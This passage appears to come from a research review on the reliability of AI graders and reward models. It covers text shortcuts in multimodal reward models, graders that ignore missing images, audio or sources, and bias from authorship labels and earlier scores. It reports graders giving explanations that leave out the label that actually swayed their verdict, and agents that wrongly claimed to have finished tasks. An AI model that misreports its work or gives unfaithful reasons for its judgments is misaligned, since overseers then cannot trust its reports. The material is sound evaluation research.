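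Answer length is only one of the clues in the text. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that preferred and rejected answers were equally long, the text-only models lost a little accuracy but still did very well. More data of the same kind doesn't help much either. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions was right on 78.8% of pairs from the other datasets, against 79.3% for one trained on 79,000. Pictures are harder to learn from than text because they contain a lot of detail unrelated to the label. Letting the model see pictures in finer detail improved its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets somewhat, but most of its dependence on text remained.

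To test whether text shortcuts caused the failures, Li and colleagues trained a text-only version of each reward model on the same examples. They then divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether the text-only model judged them correctly. The full model was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points in individual tests. Some gap is expected because two models with the same starting point and training will find many of the same pairs difficult. But a gap this large suggests that the full model was often relying on the text alone, as the text-only model did.

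Their remedy puts the twin to work during training. Let $L$ be the full model's loss on a pair and $L_t$ the twin's loss on the same pair. Each pair then counts in training with the weight

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}.$$

Suppose the full model favours the right answer by a margin of 1 in two pairs, for a loss of 0.31 on each. In the first pair, the text is misleading and the twin favours the wrong answer by 1. The twin's loss is 1.31, which gives the pair a weight of 0.81. In the second pair, the text reveals the answer and the twin favours the right answer by 3. The twin's loss is 0.05, which gives the pair a weight of 0.13. The first pair, which requires the picture, therefore counts about six times as much as the second.

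Li and colleagues connect the weight to information theory. The text leaves some uncertainty, and $\rho$ is the share of it that the picture removes. The weight is roughly $1/(2-\rho)$, so it rises from one half when the picture removes none of that uncertainty to 1 when it removes all of it. This approximation holds only if both models have learned about as much as their inputs allow.

With the new weights, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on unfamiliar datasets and fell from 91.4% to 90.2% on familiar ones. Smaller versions, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. These gains are better evidence about the cause than the comparison with the twin, because the researchers changed how much the shortcut helped in training and accuracy changed with it. The remedy requires access to training, so people who grade by prompting a commercial model can't use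 it. Zou and colleagues' remedy, in which the grader first corrects both answers against the picture, doesn't require that access.

### Black pictures and newer graders

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 graders, the newest of them from late 2025. Each one scored an answer from 1 to 10 with the proper picture, and again with a plain black picture in its place. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the new one, the measure is the average of

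$$\frac{\max(y-\hat{y},\,0)}{y-1},$$

which is 0 if the score doesn't fall and 1 if it falls all the way to the minimum. They repeated the test with an unrelated picture.

| Grader | Black picture | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
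| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 |
| Average of all graders | 0.287 | 0.516 |

At these rates, an answer that scored 9 with its proper picture would get about 1.7 from Gemini 3 Pro and about 7.5 from GPT-5.1 if the picture were replaced with a black image. Both models came out in late 2025, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than GPT-5.1, so a model's release date is a poor guide to whether it will detect a missing picture.

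A high value is weaker evidence than it looks. A black picture contradicts any answer that describes a park, whereas a missing picture doesn't. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* avoids a similar complication by leaving recordings out instead of replacing them with silence. A grader might also mark down both answers in a pair and still rank them by their detail. A low value is harder to explain away, especially with an unrelated picture, because the answer then describes things that aren't there.

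Some graders may have scored such answers highly only because they had to give a number. Lee and colleagues tested this by letting three of them, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-Critic-7B, decline to give a score. They declined 17%, 26% and 7% of the time, respectively, over the whole benchmark, which includes many cases where a verdict was still possible. In the tests with missing inputs, the scores they did give fell even less than when they had to score every answer. GPT-5 mini's average drop shrank from 0.223 to 0.153.

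Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning before the verdict makes a grader rely more or less on the picture. *MJ1* (2026) attributes poorly grounded scores to long reasoning, during which the model's attention to the picture fades. Lee and colleagues mostly found the opposite. On the black-picture test, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.539 to 0.680 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.113 to 0.391, but lowered the small Qwen3-VL model's from 0.336 to 0.177. Attention may well fade, but for most of these graders the benefit of reasoning outweighed any loss.

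Graders of computer-use agents also judge from images. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 27 models an agent's screenshots, actions and reasoning and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both newer than any that Lee and colleagues tested. Graders tended to believe an agent that wrongly declared success, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the graders relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. Sun and colleagues considered only a few models accurate enough to trust, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On a harder subset, the average grader was right 52% of the time and the best less than 70%, but people had also disagreed about most of those runs.

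### Video and sound

Researchers can also change video evidence without removing it. *IsoVRBench* (2026) shuffles the frames of an 81-frame clip or holds them still. The reward model UnifiedReward-2.0-8B was right 52.6% of the time on shuffled clips and 54.3% on held ones, close to chance. Another model, VideoReward, was right 60.8% and 71.6% of the time. These models receive only eight and ten frames of each clip, so they may have missed some changes that were visible only in the other frames.

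*VibeVideoBench* (2026) planted defects in finished videos and read the graders' reports. When the sound lagged by 0.5 or 1.5 seconds, no report mentioned the delay, and many praised the synchronisation. The average score fell by 0.11 for the shorter delay and 0.16 for the longer, about as much as it varied between two gradings of the same video. The graders may be unable to perceive such delays, but they could then have left synchronisation out of their reports. The praise suggests that they wrote what they expected to be true of a finished video.

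Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a grader is ignoring the video. In *Video Understanding Reward Modeling*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,100 pairs of answers about videos, with the answers in each pair within 25% of each other in length. GPT-5.2 was right on 62.9% of the pairs and most open models on less than 55%. The models may have ignored the videos or failed to understand them. Training on similar pairs raised one open model's accuracy from 52.4% to 62.5%. Measuring how much of that gain came from the videos would require a text-only version of the model, like Li and colleagues'.

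Developers of video reward models have begun to guard against such shortcuts. In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) have their model write out its reasoning before a separate component produces the score. In the first stage of training, they hide the reasoning at random so that the component also has to learn to score from the video itself.

The most careful test of this kind uses speech. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, used a speech synthesiser to produce the same sentence in two tones of voice, such as angry and sad, and had a language model write a suitable reply to each. A grader heard each version separately and picked the better reply. Since the words were identical and each reply was correct for one version, a grader that used only the text would make the same choice both times and score exactly 50%.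 This design removes the uncertainty about how many pairs require the audio to judge.

Without further instructions, all 11 models scored between 48% and 55%. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 55.2% to 65.3% when prompted to pay attention to emotion and tone, close to the median human listener's 63%. When it was given both versions and had to match them to the two replies, it was right 91% of the time. It could evidently detect the difference, but often didn't use it when grading one version at a time. In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the speaker had become frustrated, the median listener scored 90% and no model scored above 54.5% in ordinary grading.

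Miller and colleagues also tested the two skills separately. They asked each model to name the speaker's emotion, and they told it the emotion in writing and asked for the better reply. On items where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply 26% of the time when it had to grade from the audio. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion in the first place. The models failed in much the same way when the researchers replaced the synthetic voices with recordings of real speakers. Telling GPT-4o to listen for tone did not improve its score, which was 54.2% without the instruction and 53.8% with it.

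## Taking away the question or the source text

Researchers can also delete the question, or the source that the answer should agree with, from a grader's input. Some graders perform almost as well without the question, but deleting the source usually makes graders much worse, far more so than the image experiments would suggest.

### Mathematics solutions without the problem

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models that score solutions to math problems. Two were Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two were built on Llama 3.1 8B. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions, the reward model scored them, and the researchers checked whether the top-scoring solution was correct. They then repeated the selection with the question deleted, the wrong question attached, or half of each solution's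 steps missing.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four problem sets that range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among 8.

| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
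| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The smaller Skywork model lost 0.4 points without the question, though on MATH500, one of the four sets, it solved three more of the 500 problems. But selection added only 2.1 points even with the question, because the model that wrote the solutions already solved most of the problems it could solve without selection. The Llama models had more to gain because they chose among a much weaker model's solutions. Removing the question reduced the gain from selection by between 7% and 29% across the four reward models.

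Xu and colleagues conclude that the models reward coherent solutions and make little use of the problem. Another explanation is that deleting the question removes little information. A worked solution usually restates the problem, with a line such as "the train covers 60 kilometres in an hour and a half", so a grader can recover most of the question from it.

The wrong-question results favour the second explanation. If a model ignored the question, a wrong question would do no more harm than a missing one, but it did more harm to all four models. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. This changed the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question or swapping it for another did, especially on GSM8K. The model must have been comparing the numbers in the question with those in the solution.

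A perfect grader would also lose the whole gain from selection if it were given the wrong question, because it would find every candidate wrong and choose arbitrarily. Its accuracy would then be close to that of no selection. The larger Skywork model and both Llama models lost roughly all of their gain. The smaller Skywork model kept about half of its gain, so it may have relied less on the question, but that half is only one point.

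Checking that a question and a solution agree is still weaker than checking that the solution answers the question. Suppose a shop has 40 apples and sells 15, and the problem asks how many are left. A solution that correctly calculates that the shop sold 37.5% of its apples uses the right numbers and makes no arithmetic mistake, but it's wrong because it answers a different question. No grader could detect this error without seeing the question, and a grader that only matched numbers would miss it even then. Xu and colleagues didn't test errors of this kind separately, so their results don't settle whether graders compare more than the numbers.

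### Answers that don't restate the request

If graders recover the question from the solution, deleting the question should hurt their grading more when the answer reveals less about what the user asked for. An essay, for example, doesn't show that the user wanted fewer than 200 words. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as length, format and keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 77.9% of the violations when it was given the actual instruction, but only 37.5% when it was given just a list of the kinds of requirement that might apply.

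Reward models for general requests also use the prompt, at least when they have to compare answers to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used 378 requests, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness. Each model's average score for a request correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When the same generic instruction, such as "Please respond.", replaced every request, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The odd wording of the replacement may explain some of that fall.

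Scores for answers to the same request still clustered after the replacement, so the answers carried traces of what the user had asked. Those traces weren't enough for the models to identify which requests had received good answers. Xu and colleagues' reward models had an easier task, because they only had to rank solutions to a single problem.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test in which a reward model failed to detect when answers drifted off topic. Lu and colleagues rewrote good answers to everyday requests in two ways. Both versions were longer than the original, but one stayed on topic and the other drifted slightly. An ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, which is chance. Lu and colleagues then trained a version with an extra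 signal, a measure of how well the prompt could be reconstructed from the answer, and it scored the on-topic version higher 64.2% of the time. The drift was deliberately subtle, so the first model might still give a low score to an answer to an entirely different question.

### Graders with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran the largest set of paired experiments on source text. They gave the same grader each prompt with and without the material that the output had to respect. All three researchers work at the company Hosho. They kept their advance predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm that the predictions came before the runs.

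The simplest experiment used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of the benchmark's 11 parts, half of them supported by their source documents. Giving the three graders the source document raised each one's balanced accuracy from below 0.59 to above 0.77, with gains in all 11 parts. The share of supported claims wrongly rejected fell from 43% to 15%.

The graders had a harder task with RAGTruth, the source of the example about the cost of a second floor. Its human annotators had marked the exact words in each answer that contradicted the retrieved passages or had no basis in them. The graders had to quote the faulty text, and the researchers scored how much the quotes overlapped with the annotators' marks. The test used 250 answers with errors and 50 without.

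| Grader | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but Opus without the source scored well below Gemini with the source. Opus's advantage over Gemini was 0.024 when neither had the source and 0.140 when both did, so the more capable grader was worth paying for only when it had the source. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three models are too few to show that no grader without the source could do better.

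The blind graders in this experiment flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, while informed graders flagged 25% to 57%. On FRANK, a set of news summaries with a factuality label for each sentence, blind Gemini caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it caught 84% of the faulty sentences and flagged 31% of the correct ones, so the source mainly reduced false positives. The instructions probably encouraged overflagging, because they listed types of defect to look for, and a defect counted if any of three runs reported it. The models that checked feedback on students' programs had the opposite tendency and approved most of the invalid feedback. A grader without evidence may therefore be too harsh or too lenient, depending on the task and the wording of the prompt.

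### The matching problem

Some of Kumar and colleagues' other results depend on how they matched the grader's free-text complaints to the errors that annotators had marked. On 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, they first had a small language model decide whether a complaint referred to a marked error. Under this method, giving the grader the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. They also tried counting a match whenever the complaint quoted text that overlapped with the marked error, and the grader then found 95% of errors without the source and 92% with it.

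The quotation method overstates how well blind graders identify errors, because a grader that objects to most of an answer will quote most of its errors whether or not the objections are correct. The language-model method avoids this problem but relies on another model to match complaints to errors, and no person checked its decisions. A model from a second family made the same decision in 92% of blind cases and 96% of informed ones. When the researchers paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, the matching model accepted 3 of 300 pairs. The LLM-AggreFact results and the F1 scores in the table are safer evidence because they don't use either method.

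Most of the researchers' predictions missed their thresholds, and three results were significant in the opposite direction. In one of the three, giving the grader the original sentence lowered the share of translation errors it found by 7 points for English to German and 11 for English to Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the original sentence made the grader focus more on meaning and less on other mistakes, in languages it reads less well.

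### Which text helps

A grader can find nearly as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. On 166 RAGTruth answers, the researchers kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The grader found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the researchers' threshold for success.

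The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the grader still found 87.0% of the errors, or 94% of its full recall, when only those sentences were removed. Recall hardly distinguishes the useful tenth from the other nine tenths, since a grader that is quick to report errors finds most of them anyway. False alarms, which nearly tripled when the closest sentences were missing, distinguish them much better.

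A document that only looks relevant can do harm. The researchers replaced the true source with one of about the same length, taken from another answer of the same type. The grader raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with the wrong source, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the true one. It also found more of the real errors with the wrong source than with none, 76% against 61%, apparently because it objected more often overall. Irrelevant text did much less harm when the true source was also present, with ten extra documents lowering the grader's recall by about 5 points.

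A correct reference answer can also mislead a grader. Each FRANK article has a summary written by a person, and many evaluation systems would give the grader something like it.

| Material shown with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
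| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that were faulty. Giving the grader the reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had provided. Two repeat runs gave almost the same balanced accuracy. Precision probably fell because two good summaries of an article can select different facts. If the reference leaves out a true sentence, that sentence looks unsupported to a grader that compares the two summaries, even when the article supports it. The grader could have checked the article, but its verdicts resembled those it gave with the reference alone.

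References work much better when a question has a single correct answer. The question-answering part of HaluEval contains both correct and invented answers. The grader's balanced accuracy on it was 0.645 when given only the question and the answer to be graded, 0.852 when also given the background text, and 0.919 when given the correct answer instead of the background text. The last figure is partly due to simple matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

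On the same dataset, removing the question raised a blind grader's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, another result opposite to what Kumar and colleagues had predicted. The grader rejected 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers' explanation is that the question prompted the grader to form its own idea of the answer, which it then used as a reference. If so, this is a clear case of a grader judging from a prior, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the explanation remains a guess.

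The 0.790 also shows how much a grader can learn from an answer alone. Nothing else in the prompt could have told it which answers were invented, so it must have used general knowledge or features of the writing. The background text adds only about 6 points to that figure but 21 to the score of the blind grader that saw the question, so the measured value of evidence depends a good deal on what the blind grader sees.

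### Facts that are missing from the answer

Even a grader with the full source can miss what an answer leaves out. This matters for AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, listed the facts in each consultation's transcript and prepared a note that contained them. They then made a flawed copy with a single error by removing a fact, adding a false one or altering one. The main comparison used 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration. Graders always had the transcript. The researchers measured how often a grader scored the flawed note below the clean one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5.

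Across eight grader designs, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The designs varied in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the grader gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether the researchers asked once or eight times. The best combination reached 0.634 on all omissions and 0.683 on those the researchers rated critical, such as a missing allergy.

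In practice, a grader sees a single note without a clean copy to compare it with. Under that condition, the same design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of an omission by only about 1.3. Two designs that answered yes or no flagged more than 40% of the notes with omissions, but also flagged 32% of the clean ones.

The information limit can't explain these failures, because the transcript contained the missing fact. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission gives the grader nothing in the note to check. The grader can check a false statement by searching the transcript for support, but to find an omission it has to start from the transcript and search the note. Physicians may not share this weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about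 as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

The researchers tested this account by changing the task. In one method, the grader listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checked whether each one appeared in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones, so a flag multiplied the odds that a note had an omission by about 9. A single prompt telling the grader to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. Both methods missed most omissions, and both failed when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

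Fox works at Composo, which uses a grader of this type in its own product. The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers made the pairs with added or altered content in an earlier round than most of the omission pairs, and they ran the eight designs on a GPT model with reasoning switched off to keep costs realistic. Under that setting, the single prompt that worked best had done little better than chance, and it improved only when the model could reason. A Gemini model, which can't run without reasoning, showed the same gap, scoring about 0.95 on additions and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. But one Gemini design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate below 4%, so the near-total failure on single notes doesn't apply to every model.

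Reference texts written by experts can also be flawed. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes from two public datasets with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in some material way, most often by leaving something out. Graders that used these notes as the standard would mark down a draft for including facts that the clinician had omitted.

### Why a document helped more than a picture

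Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both the text and the image experiments. On LLM-AggreFact, having the source document raised its balanced accuracy by 22 points. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, having the picture raised its accuracy by only 2.0 points on one benchmark and 2.5 on the other. Because the same model produced both results, the use of newer models can't explain the difference between them.

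The two figures measure slightly different things, which explains a small part of the gap. Kumar and colleagues balanced their claims, while the more informative answer was right in 68% of Zou and colleagues' pairs on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Pictures helped more on the other 32%, so balancing the pairs would raise the measured gain. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the picture's benefit on those pairs and its benefit on the rest, then

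$$\text{balanced gain} = \text{IRS} + (0.50 - 0.32)\,\Delta.$$

The largest $\Delta$ that Zou and colleagues found for any model was 18.6 points. A $\Delta$ that large would add 3.3 to Gemini's gain of 2.0, bringing it to 5.3 at most, about a quarter of its gain from documents.

The tasks also differed. In the text experiment, the grader decided whether a document supported a single claim. In the image experiment, it chose between two complete answers under instructions that mentioned helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy, so it could notice a false statement and still prefer the answer that contained it. The standard of correctness also differed, because people had labelled each claim as supported or unsupported but had only said which answer they preferred for each picture pair. Some of those preferences depend on things that can't be checked against a picture.

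Another possible explanation is that models read documents better than pictures. Zou and colleagues had graders write a caption for the picture and use it while judging, which changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. That counts a little against this explanation, but a general caption often leaves out the detail on which the answers differ. The speech experiment with two tones of voice also counts against it, because Gemini 3 Pro often chose the wrong reply even when it could recognise the emotion.

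The contrast between text and images is not consistent. Documents added only 2.5 points on HaluEval's dialogues and 1.1 on its summaries of long documents, gains as small as those from pictures and too small to distinguish from zero. Some newer image graders also gave much lower scores when a black picture replaced the real one. Whether the evidence is inside or outside the answer seems to matter more than whether it is text or an image. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by how much of the evidence for each was outside the answer. Providing the source lowered detection by 10 points on average when all the evidence was in the answer, and raised it by 21 points when all of it was outside. The correlation between the share of evidence outside the answer and the change in detection was 0.65, or 0.58 without the two translation sets.

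That pattern can't explain the park bench case, where all the evidence was in the photograph and the grader still chose the invented name. The form of the task more likely explains that choice, but these experiments changed the task and the medium together. To separate their effects, the same grader would have to check the same claims one at a time and in pairs, first against a picture and then against a full written description of it.

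## Adding misleading information while the evidence stays the same

Researchers can also keep the evidence the same and add a statement that has no bearing on the quality of the work, such as an invented date or author. The grader judges the same work with and without the statement, or with two opposite versions of it. Nothing else in the request changes, so any systematic change in the verdict must come from the statement.

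Adding a misleading statement tests whether a grader will stick to the evidence when other information conflicts with it. Removing the evidence can't test this, because it only measures how much accuracy the grader gains from the evidence. Adding a statement also works without an answer key. If a grader prefers the first of two stories under one set of labels and the second after researchers swap the labels, the stories alone can't explain both verdicts. Because the researchers know what caused the change, they can also check whether the grader's written explanation mentions it.

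The method requires a consistent grader, because one that answers partly at random will change some verdicts even without the misleading information. Researchers handle this by switching off the randomness in the model's output or by averaging many runs. They have suspected for some time that graders would fail such tests. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of grader biases, included deference to authorities and to majority opinion.

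### Authorship and date labels

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations posted on Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench benchmark. After each pair, they added a line with made-up labels stating who had written each text, or when. They ran every pair a second time with the labels swapped.

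GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other answer was labelled 1950. With the dates swapped, it chose the same answers 42% of the time, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On stories, the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. Labelling one story as human-written and the other as AI-written shifted choices towards the supposedly human story by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. On factual answers, GPT-4o favoured those labelled "human expert" over those labelled "unknown source" by 18 points.

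Several of the other shifts were between 3 and 7 points, which are too small to interpret with 100 pairs. For example, if 10 verdicts move towards a label and 3 move away from it, the net shift is 7 points, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with six graders and more kinds of label. The table gives the shifts on the stories, in percentage points towards the first label named in each column. GPT-4o's results for dates are the same in both papers, so on dates the later paper adds evidence only about the other models.

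| Grader | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

These are net differences, so the number of verdicts that changed may be higher. Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. The graders may respond mainly to labels associated with quality in their training data, or their developers may have trained them not to discriminate by gender and ethnicity.

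A date can be relevant. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, so a grader that couldn't check the facts would have some reason to prefer a newer one. Such a reason is harder to find for stories, where Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points.

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared AI graders with people using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote versions in 30 of those styles. For each style, 13 models and 556 people chose the version that matched it better. Without author labels, the models chose GPT-4's version about half the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped, a difference of 34.3 percentage points. For people, the difference was 13.7 points. The labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", which don't name Queneau,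 produced a similar bias in the models, so his fame doesn't explain it.

Literary style is largely a matter of taste, but one of the exercises had a rule that a grader could check, a ban on the letter "e". The English translation of Queneau's version obeyed the rule, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when it was correctly labeled, and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as the work of a human author. People chose it less often under the false label, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 under the correct one, although these groups are small.

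Labels can also make graders disagree with each other. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely with each other when no source was given, but much less when one was named. All four models, especially the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a Chinese person.

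### Previous scores

A grader in an automated system often sees an earlier verdict on the same work. For example, if a system sends a draft back for revision until it passes, the prompt for grading the new draft may still contain the last score. Psychologists call it anchoring when an estimate stays too close to a number seen beforehand, and clinicians use the term for sticking to a first diagnosis.

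*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as graders on 20 fixed texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The graders scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the scoring instructions. In another, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In a third, it also gave an attempt number and a previous score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The researchers made 192,000 requests, of which 185,271 produced a usable score.

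The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Grader | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's $d$ | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
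| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, though for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 the interval only just excludes zero. The interval for Claude is so wide because the experiment covers only 20 texts, even though the large number of requests makes the average for each text precise. Scores for code review fell by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of task. This may be because code contains definite faults for a grader to find.

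It is less clear that the graders moved towards the particular number they saw. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also included the attempt number and score. A previous score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score. Every previous score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the new scores. The attempt number may also account for part of the fall.

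Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw the message alone, but only 11.3% when it also saw the classifier's label. For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label. Its accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5% with the wrong one. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without a label.

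### Whether the stated reason drove the verdict

In the 2025 experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues, a developer could not have detected the labels' influence by reading the graders' explanations of their verdicts. None of the explanations mentioned the labels. The graders instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even where swapping the labels had reversed the verdict.

Marioriyad and colleagues found some exceptions in their 2026 experiment. On the factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations but still favoured the newer answer by 37 points. Qwen3 mentioned them in 57% and still favoured the newer answer by 32 points. On the stories, Gemma 3 never mentioned the dates and Qwen3 did so 5% of the time, although both models' verdicts shifted by about 30 points.

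A model can also mention a label that had little or no effect on its choice. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations for the factual answers and Gemma 3 in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen3's choices by only 3 points and Gemma 3's by 0. Someone relying on the explanations would therefore have missed most of the labels that affected the choices and suspected one that had almost no effect.

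These explanations are poor evidence about the verdicts because the required format put the choice before the reason. A language model writes its output in order, so the wording of the reason can't have influenced the choice.

Haverals and Martin examined how the reasons changed in 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. The model's choice reversed in 32.5% of these pairs. When it did, at least one of the criteria in the explanation almost always changed to support the other passage too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version under the correct labels and dismissed them as excessive under the swapped ones. Arguments about obeying a formal rule appeared in both explanations in 1,204 pairs, and in 30% of those the argument supported a different passage after the swap.

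These explanations may be partly accurate. A label could change how natural or inventive a passage seems to the grader, and that impression could decide the verdict. The explanation "more natural" would then describe a real step toward the verdict but omit the label that produced the impression. The experiments can't distinguish this case from one in which the model came up with the reason only after choosing.

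A test by Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looks at explanations when the verdict stays the same. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ the label, $r$ the verdict and $\phi(e)$ some measurable feature of the explanation $e$. A grader is cue-invariant if

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X].$$

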